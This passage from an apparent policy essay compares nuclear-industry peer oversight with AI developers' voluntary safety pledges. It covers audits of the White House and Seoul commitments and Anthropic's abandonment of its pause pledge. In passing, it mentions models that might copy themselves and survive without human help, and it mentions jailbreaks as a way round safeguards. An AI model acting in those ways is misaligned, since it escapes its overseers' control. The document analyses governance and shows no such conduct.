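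INPO continuously collects data from each plant and sends inspection teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. When inspectors find a serious gap, they record it as an area for improvement, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). They then present their findings to the company's chief executive in person.

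INPO also grades each plant. In the 1980s, its grades ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps its reports confidential, but at a closed annual meeting its president shows the chief executives one another's grades. Jim von Suskil, a vice president at the power company NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that the other executives challenge those whose plants have done badly about their decisions and how they will improve.

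If embarrassment doesn't work, INPO can bypass the chief executive and go to the company's board. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium or reduce its coverage, according to a presentation hosted by the think tank CSIS. The insurer is protecting its own money, as the diamond dealers did when they refused credit to a defaulter. Some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more.

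INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC did its own inspection and closed the plant. Rees called the regulator the "gorilla in the closet". A utility that defies its peers knows that the NRC may inspect it next.

The industry's shared naval background also helped. Zack Pate, who ran INPO in the 1980s and 1990s, had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was famous for his strictness. Pate (2015) recalled that by about 1990 the programme's veterans included nine of INPO's top eleven executives, two successive chairmen of the NRC and, at some plants, more than half of the control room operators. They had learned the same standards and found it easy to trust one another. Pate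 was praising an organisation he had led, but the careers he lists are a matter of record.

Pate says American reactors went from being among the worst performers in the world to among the best, and Rees gives INPO much of the credit. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every American plant belonged to it. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms inside and outside their association, but researchers can't do the same for American reactors. The reactors may also have improved because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience. King and Lenox also point out that INPO had an easier task than the chemical association, because it had fewer members and they hardly competed with one another in government-regulated electricity markets.

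The system now faces newcomers who do compete. Camacho found that of nine companies in a government programme to start up new kinds of reactor quickly, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join but that it was too early to commit. A shared reputation has not been enough to bring them in, even though an accident at one of their reactors could hurt every operator. The NRC is also planning fewer inspections, which its chairman justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If operators listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, cutting inspections could weaken INPO's influence as well as the NRC's.

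### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, a member of INPO, ignored the group's warnings about its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, Pate wrote to one of the company's directors and listed the warnings INPO had given over more than three years. Austin (1988), an executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO had found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant the lowest grade, 5. The company's managers were defensive about the findings, so INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. Pate also met him privately in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had raised the grade to 4.

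On 31 March 1987, less than five months after INPO gave that better grade, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigators heard that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at one time or another. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights, and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. The NRC fined dozens of operators.

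INPO's inspectors had correctly blamed weak management, but Pate's chronology gives no sign that they had caught anyone sleeping. Operators presumably stayed awake during inspections. Even expert inspectors with wide access missed the problem, so AI developers should not expect an occasional visit to reveal how a company normally behaves.

Because of the shutdown, the company needed its peers' help. Its chief executive asked INPO for a panel of advisers from the industry, but he and his colleagues went on blaming the plant rather than head office. In September 1987, against the panel's advice, they gave the same explanation to the NRC's commissioners, who did not accept it. When INPO presented more bad findings in October, the chief executive asked why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

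Pate therefore took the matter to the board. When Austin forwarded the letter, he wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility for its inadequate response. The company's president and chief executive both left their posts in 1988, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years while the plant was earning money, but it worked once the NRC had made defiance expensive. INPO's long record of warnings also made it hard for the board to believe that the operators alone were to blame.

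### What AI developers have and lack

A disaster involving one AI company's model could lead to strict laws for all developers, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators. Unlike a utility in the 1980s, a developer can also win the customers that a disgraced rival loses. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, which led them to set up a programme that for years required little of its members. This shared risk gives rivals a motive to organise, but they can satisfy it just by improving the industry's image.

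Inspection is harder among developers than among utilities. A utility could lend INPO an engineer without fearing that he would steal its customers, but an engineer from a rival AI laboratory might leave an inspection with valuable ideas about how to train a model. Developers do let some outside groups test their models before release, but the developer usually decides what the testers see and how long they have. The chemical industry's experience also suggests inspectors should measure the danger itself. At an AI developer, they would test whether users can get round a model's safeguards, as well as check that the company has a procedure for reviewing them.

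In 1940 a physicist needed a journal, and after 1976 a biologist needed NIH funding. An AI developer needs neither, because it can announce results on its own website and sell its model to the public. It does need computer chips, data centres and investors. The companies that supply them could make safety a condition of doing business, but they profit from a developer's growth, and some own shares in the developers they supply. Insurers would be better placed to set conditions because they lose money when things go wrong, but they would have to be able to estimate the risk, and a developer would have to need the insurance enough to accept their terms.

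AI developers also face a weaker legal threat than nuclear operators did. Regulators can investigate an American developer for deceiving its customers, but no federal agency licenses its models, so none can revoke a licence. A proposed AI standards body could copy INPO's inspections and grades fairly easily, but INPO inspected and graded Peach Bottom for years, and the plant's managers did little until the NRC closed it.

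## How far have AI developers kept their joint pledges?

Unlike INPO's inspectors, who could enter Peach Bottom, researchers who check whether AI developers have kept their joint pledges to governments rarely get inside the companies, so they rely mostly on what the companies publish. They have assessed two such pledges, one made to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The first deadlines under a third, the White House Accord of September 2026, fall at the end of December 2026.

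### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could comply with much of it by not releasing a model more powerful than its competitors' best. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

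For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since they signed. Six replied. They were doing more red-teaming and putting more watermarks on AI-generated content, but Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the replies, said it was unclear whether they would have done so without the pledges.

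Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, was more critical in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He thought most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, they had promised to reward outsiders who found weaknesses in their systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta had such programmes, but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The promise was so vague that these programmes arguably still complied.

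Bommasani then helped carry out a more systematic audit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only evidence the companies themselves published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

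One indicator came from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. The White House text didn't explain what empowering them meant. A company earned the point if it identified such a team and published something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed because their documents described safety assessments before a launch and staff who could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies got zero. Some of them may have had powerful teams they never described, and the documents don't prove that Google's or Inflection's team ever stopped a launch.

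The average company scored 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
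| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. One of them, Palantir, has zero in the paper's text but full marks in a detailed table. Using the table's score would raise the average for that commitment to 23%.

### Disclosure is not conduct

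These scores measure what companies disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a company could fulfil most of the others privately and still score zero on them. This probably explains much of the low score for protecting model weights. Companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, but publishing details of their defences could help a thief. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

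Companies could also earn points without doing much. Fourteen of the 16 got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight made models that produced either. Those eight still averaged 84% on this commitment. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety, because all of them belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

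OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming are a more serious example. According to Transformer, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, its 2024 model, into a single week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Wang and colleagues' scoring rules did not allow them to consider this, though the rules did treat every company alike. OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, although Stein-Perlman had complained months earlier that its programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the programme by the end of the year, or the scorers may have been more generous than he was.

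### Did early signers do better?

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

Six of the seven early signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Those six took the top six places, averaging 74%. Inflection, the only early signer outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Its score suggests that signing early was not enough to make a company do well, though this is only one company, and its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had left for Microsoft by then.

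Peer pressure within the Forum, which publishes advice on how to carry out such commitments, may not explain its members' scores. The members include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford larger safety teams and more thorough reports. Membership also directly helped them earn one of the 30 points, which was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. A fair test would compare similar companies inside and outside the Forum, as King and Lenox did for chemical firms, but there are too few frontier developers to do this well.

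The Biden White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments it had secured. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 companies explicitly said they would stick to them. Inflection said it would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't break a promise, but the companies evidently saw no need to reassure anyone.

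### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a more specific promise from 16 companies. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or release a model at all if no safeguards could keep it below the thresholds.

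That final promise is a pause pledge, but companies kept a lot of control over it. They set their own thresholds and decided whether their safeguards were good enough. They could also change their approach if they published their reasons, and withhold details that were too commercially sensitive to make public.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, kept track of who had published. Its list from the months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the 16 companies in three groups:

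- **Published a framework:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was a draft.
- **Published something narrower:** IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- **Published nothing:** Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Several of the frameworks appeared around the week of the Paris summit. This timing is the best sign that a joint pledge changed what companies did, because they are unlikely to have all finished then by chance. But the companies that missed the deadline did not catch up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks that December. The two added to the original ten, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later.

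A company could also publish its framework on time but fall short of what it had promised to include. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the frameworks against each component of the promise and found that most signatories had missed at least one. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which hadn't. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but deciding whether its thresholds are clear enough takes an expert, and experts may disagree.

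### The review of July 2026

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The story covered the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The institute gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. It relied on public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside AI experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed.

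The reviewers' main complaint about broken promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their pause pledges. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic made its change when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the institute urged it to reverse that change.

Such a change fits badly with the Seoul commitments, which had no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful. A company that released a model above its own threshold because a rival had done the same would seem to break its promise not to release such a model at all. But the company could reply that the commitments allowed its approach to evolve, and that it had published its reasons. Both readings are defensible, so critics would find it hard to prove that the company broke its word.

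The Future of Life Institute also gave examples of frameworks that would be hard to enforce even inside the companies. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework more than a year after the Paris summit.

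Military work followed a similar pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but they gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic did keep some narrower limits, and it lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. It was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The grades don't measure how many promises a company kept. DeepSeek was not among the original Seoul signatories, so its F mostly reflects practices the reviewers found inadequate. The Future of Life Institute also isn't neutral about these companies. Axios reported that its chair, Max Tegmark, accused them of "sprinting toward a cliff" when the institute released the review. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The finding on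 pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a company's policy.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a new voluntary agreement with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company promised four layers of controls, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes from the document:

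1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls are working as intended.
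4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In effect, the phrase leaves enforcement to conscience and disapproval. He also said that he would name someone to oversee the Accord and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise. The companies accepted that legislators might eventually turn the four steps into law.

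On 3 December, the White House met the companies and announced dates, which CNA reported:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

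The dates make some breaches much easier to spot than they were under the 2023 commitments. By January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is. They will find it harder to judge whether its internal controls are "robust", as the Accord requires, or whether its minimum standards are high enough.

Some of the promises also require little that is new. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to before. The audit by Wang and colleagues supports this. Five of the six companies that signed the Accord, all except xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments, and all five had published evidence of using outside red-teamers by the end of 2024. These companies therefore had some experience with outside testing, although checking a company's whole system of controls is a bigger job than attacking one model.

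Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that each company may choose its own auditor, because the Accord does not create a common one or specify a single way of testing. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators already face potential conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also lack reliable methods. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a test's results are a good guide to how a model will behave in other settings.

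The auditor's task under the Accord is also similar to that of auditors in the chemical industry, who checked companies' management systems, but emissions showed no discernible improvement. An AI auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as intended even if the company intended it to catch very little. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could solve this problem if the standards are demanding.

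### Cost, vagueness or visibility?

Companies mostly kept promises that required little of them or were useful to them. They described what their models could do, joined forums and, in most cases, published a safety framework. They did worse at documenting safety tests and outside scrutiny, and the largest developers weakened their promises to stop. Burden, vagueness and visibility could each explain part of this pattern, but they are hard to separate because burdensome promises are often also vague and hidden.

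Two indicators in the White House audit help to separate the effect of cost from that of visibility. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. Both indicators belong to the commitment on public reporting, and outsiders can check either one by reading what a company publishes, so visibility can't explain the gap. Reporting capabilities advertises a model, whereas a safety evaluation costs money and may embarrass the company. Some of the other 11 may have had no evaluations to report, but that would also suggest that they were unwilling to pay for them.

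Vagueness matters mainly because it makes breaches hard to establish. In the audit, the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their judgments, even though they applied the same indicators to published documents. Scorers awarding points at random, at the average rate, would have agreed about half the time. The audit's agreement rate gives a rough idea of *q*, the probability in the deterrence calculation that people agree on whether a company broke its promise. Journalists and customers, who have no agreed criteria, would probably disagree more often.

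More precise wording also made gaps easier to spot. Eight companies showed that they used outside red-teamers, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every type of risk the White House had listed. Without that list, all eight could have claimed to have kept their promise.

Visibility seems to help when a promise is fairly easy to keep. The Seoul deadline was public and a missing framework was easy to notice, which may be why several companies published theirs just in time. Yet Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline and still had no published framework in July 2026. Whatever criticism they faced was evidently not enough to make them produce one, though ten other companies had.

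The most convincing explanation for the retreat from pause pledges is that keeping them would be costly. The pledges were public, and the companies changed them openly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three highest scores in the White House audit, so a good record on disclosure did not predict that a company would keep its most costly promise. This doesn't make them less trustworthy than Mistral, which had no framework to weaken. But it does mean that whether the Accord's signatories hire an auditor by 31 December will be weak evidence of how they will behave under pressure.

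## What happened when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge?

Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge is the closest thing so far to a test of whether disapproval alone can make a frontier developer keep an expensive promise. The company published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its staff and critics argued for years about what the policy required. Anthropic itself announced the change when it dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, so the chance that others would find out, *p* in the rough sum for deterrence, was in effect 1.

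### The pledge of 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely copying the American government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

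The policy also set out how a pause would begin. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts both computing power and improvements in training methods. The tests would give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

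Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and not merely because a competitor was less careful. A footnote on how to measure danger added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement to the British government later that year, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy it was "unilaterally adopting".

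Anthropic could also amend the policy, though it expected most updates to be incremental. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. But the trust only had a right to be consulted, so nobody outside Anthropic could veto an amendment.

### How the escape clause widened

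The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the pause pledge and repeated it in the first sentence of its summary. It also widened the escape clause, in a footnote eleven pages into the main text.

| Version | When Anthropic might relax its safeguards | What it would owe in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly |
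| 2.0 (October 2024) | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Admit the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No clause needed for the strictest safeguards, because Anthropic no longer promises to adopt them alone | Publish regular reports on the risks and its reasons for going ahead |

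In the second version of the policy, Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little to the risk if a rival had already made the world dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 footnote. It also meant that every safeguard in the policy was conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity.

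Anthropic also dropped another promise, with less notice. In 2023, it had said that it would define level 4, and the tests for it, before training a level 3 model. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards as a precaution, but its policy did not contain the detailed level 4 tests. A spokesperson told a journalist who asked about this that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not include the removal of the promise, although a marked-up comparison linked from the same page showed it.

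### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause and stopped specifying safeguards for levels well beyond the company's current models. It also turned a requirement for a future level, security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would work towards the industry-wide recommendations but could not promise to follow them alone.

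Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. It also kept the officer who oversees the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

Anthropic introduced two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for the coming months and years, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including internal-only models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals already create similar risks, its board and the trust must approve the report. An outside expert has to review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text from the published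 version.

Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they were clearly better and cost about the same. Williams and Freund say the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not keep up, but it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

This resembles the conditional promise in Han and colleagues' simulation, except that its players could see whether a partner had kept its promise. Anthropic has to judge its rivals' private safeguards from outside, and it decides for itself whether they are good enough to trigger its own.

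### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. Speaking for himself and not the company, he argued that the old pledge had been a mistake.

First, he thought a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful companies, some of which would welcome it. Anthropic gave the same reason in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which followed in April. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

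A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but Karnofsky doubted it would. He expected a long period in which a company could not prove its models either safe or dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had adopted its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious biological risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on such inconclusive evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

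Karnofsky's second argument was that the old thresholds gave the company an incentive not to declare a danger. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would badly hurt the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were good enough. He wanted to remove that temptation, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

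He also said he had always seen the policy as a first draft, and that a voluntary pause was never a central goal. The policy was meant to give companies a reason to work hard on safeguards and to try out rules that legislators could later adopt. He now thought that meeting the security requirements for the higher levels would mean pausing for perhaps years. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

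The argument about a lone pause is the strongest of the three, but it depends on Anthropic remaining more careful than the companies it is trying to match. One critic replied that a developer who races to match a careless rival has stopped being cautious. The second argument is based on a real problem with letting a company judge whether its own promise applies. But that problem is at least as good a reason to let someone else judge as it is to remove the consequence. Karnofsky wanted more outside review, but he thought suitable reviewers were scarce and that committing to it early was risky.

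### What had staff told people?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. By his account, they contrasted it with vaguer assurances and told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He said they also told him the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers, a level of protection he had told them was unachievable.

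His best written evidence is an exchange from 2023. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the pledge and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the dispute, that Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause.

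After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger replied that he had been defending the clarity of the text, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. His reply is accurate about the words he was answering, but the critic had asked when the company would "actually pause", and a reader would reasonably have taken Hubinger's earlier answer as reassurance about what Anthropic would do.

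Other critics said that people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. His challenge is fair, because Habryka's account establishes that staff made strong claims to him, but he was a sceptic who did not rely on them. Showing how many people did would require testimony from researchers who joined Anthropic, or turned down other work, because of the pledge.

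Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, suggested that Anthropic had used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought the impression that the company would not push AI capabilities forward had mattered more. He said that staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound firmer than they were and deserved criticism for it. He would not comment on whether the commitments had helped Anthropic raise money.

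Thomas also said that since January 2025, staff had been able to read early discussion of something like version 3.0. So the pledge stayed public for more than a year while people at the company knew it was being reconsidered.

### A justified breach can still have a price

Much of the argument was about whether Anthropic should be blamed even if the new policy was better. Mowshowitz thought the company had broken promises that people relied on, and that it was right to admit it would not keep them. He thought it should still face consequences, because having a good reason to break a promise does not remove them. Habryka agreed that Anthropic should be held accountable, in his view for having made the old policy at all. He considered that policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it.

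This position makes sense if companies are penalized for making careless promises as well as for breaking them. If companies escape blame whenever a pledge turns out to be impractical, they can gain trust by making impractical pledges. The penalty would lead them to promise less and to mean what they promise, even if it never caused any company to pause development.

Williams and Freund were more forgiving. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new reports. But they complained that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work, and argued that if it blames competition for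 its retreat, it should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. They thought it could also have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

### The penalties

The most visible penalty was criticism. Time reported that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, and most mainstream coverage Mowshowitz saw was similar. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn and told Time that stopping training would not have helped anyone. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute mocked the company.

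Anthropic also lost some people's trust. Mowshowitz said he would now read its commitments as statements of intent. One of his readers no longer took anything the company said at face value. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalled that staff had told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI. After it did, he said, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Dropping the pledge disappointed people like him a second time, and they trusted the company's next promise less.

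But the people best placed to punish Anthropic were divided. Some AI safety researchers defended the change, and one argued that racing had become the right move. Others had expected it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said he had never had any confidence in the policy. People who had never trusted Anthropic had no trust to withdraw, so they could add little to the cost *c* in the repeated game.

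Critics may also have targeted the wrong company. The reader who had lost all trust in Anthropic was distressed that people seemed angrier with it than with OpenAI, which the reader thought had cared less about safety from the start. If companies attract more anger for abandoning a strict pledge than for never making one, they can best avoid criticism by promising little.

Neither Mowshowitz nor Williams and Freund report heavier penalties, such as resignations over version 3.0, the loss of customers or investors, or action by a rival against Anthropic. They wrote within about five weeks of the change and were not trying to count such losses, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that there were none. Some losses would also be very hard to detect, since a researcher who decides not to apply to Anthropic has no reason to announce it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had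 won it some credit even from Mowshowitz by April, makes it harder to attribute any overall change in its reputation to the policy.

Williams and Freund worried that rivals would treat the change as permission to weaken their own pledges. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the industry punished companies for dropping a pause pledge, but it does not show that the three companies were following Anthropic. They may have had the same reasons as Anthropic, and some may have moved first.

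### What a pause would have cost

Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building models that crossed the higher thresholds within two years. If the required security then took years to develop, Anthropic would have had to pause while its rivals released several generations of models. It had planned to keep serving its existing models during a pause, so its income would not have stopped at once. But customers who wanted the best model would have had a growing reason to leave, and Karnofsky expected a pause to help rivals raise money and recruit.

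The known penalties very likely did not come close to this. Their size also matters less than how they compare with the penalty for waiting. Suppose a company would lose 100 by pausing, 40 in trust by breaking the pledge at the last moment, and 10 by amending it early. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the pledge will ever require a pause. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of losing 40, because it would break the pledge rather than pause and lose 100. That is an expected loss of 20, so the company amends the pledge now and loses only 10.

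To make this company keep its pledge and pause, critics would have to raise the penalty for a late breach above 100 and the penalty for an early amendment above 50. If they raised only the penalty for amending, and it went above 20, the company would do better to say nothing and break the pledge at the last moment. Mowshowitz faced this problem when he thanked Anthropic for its honesty while insisting that it should face consequences for what it had done. The thanks encourage companies to admit early that they won't keep a promise, but they also reduce the penalty for abandoning one.

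Fear of embarrassment seems to have helped with less demanding promises. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for biological weapons. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders made the work harder for those teams to neglect. As an insider who worked on the policy, Karnofsky may be biased in its favor, but he was also arguing for replacing much of it.

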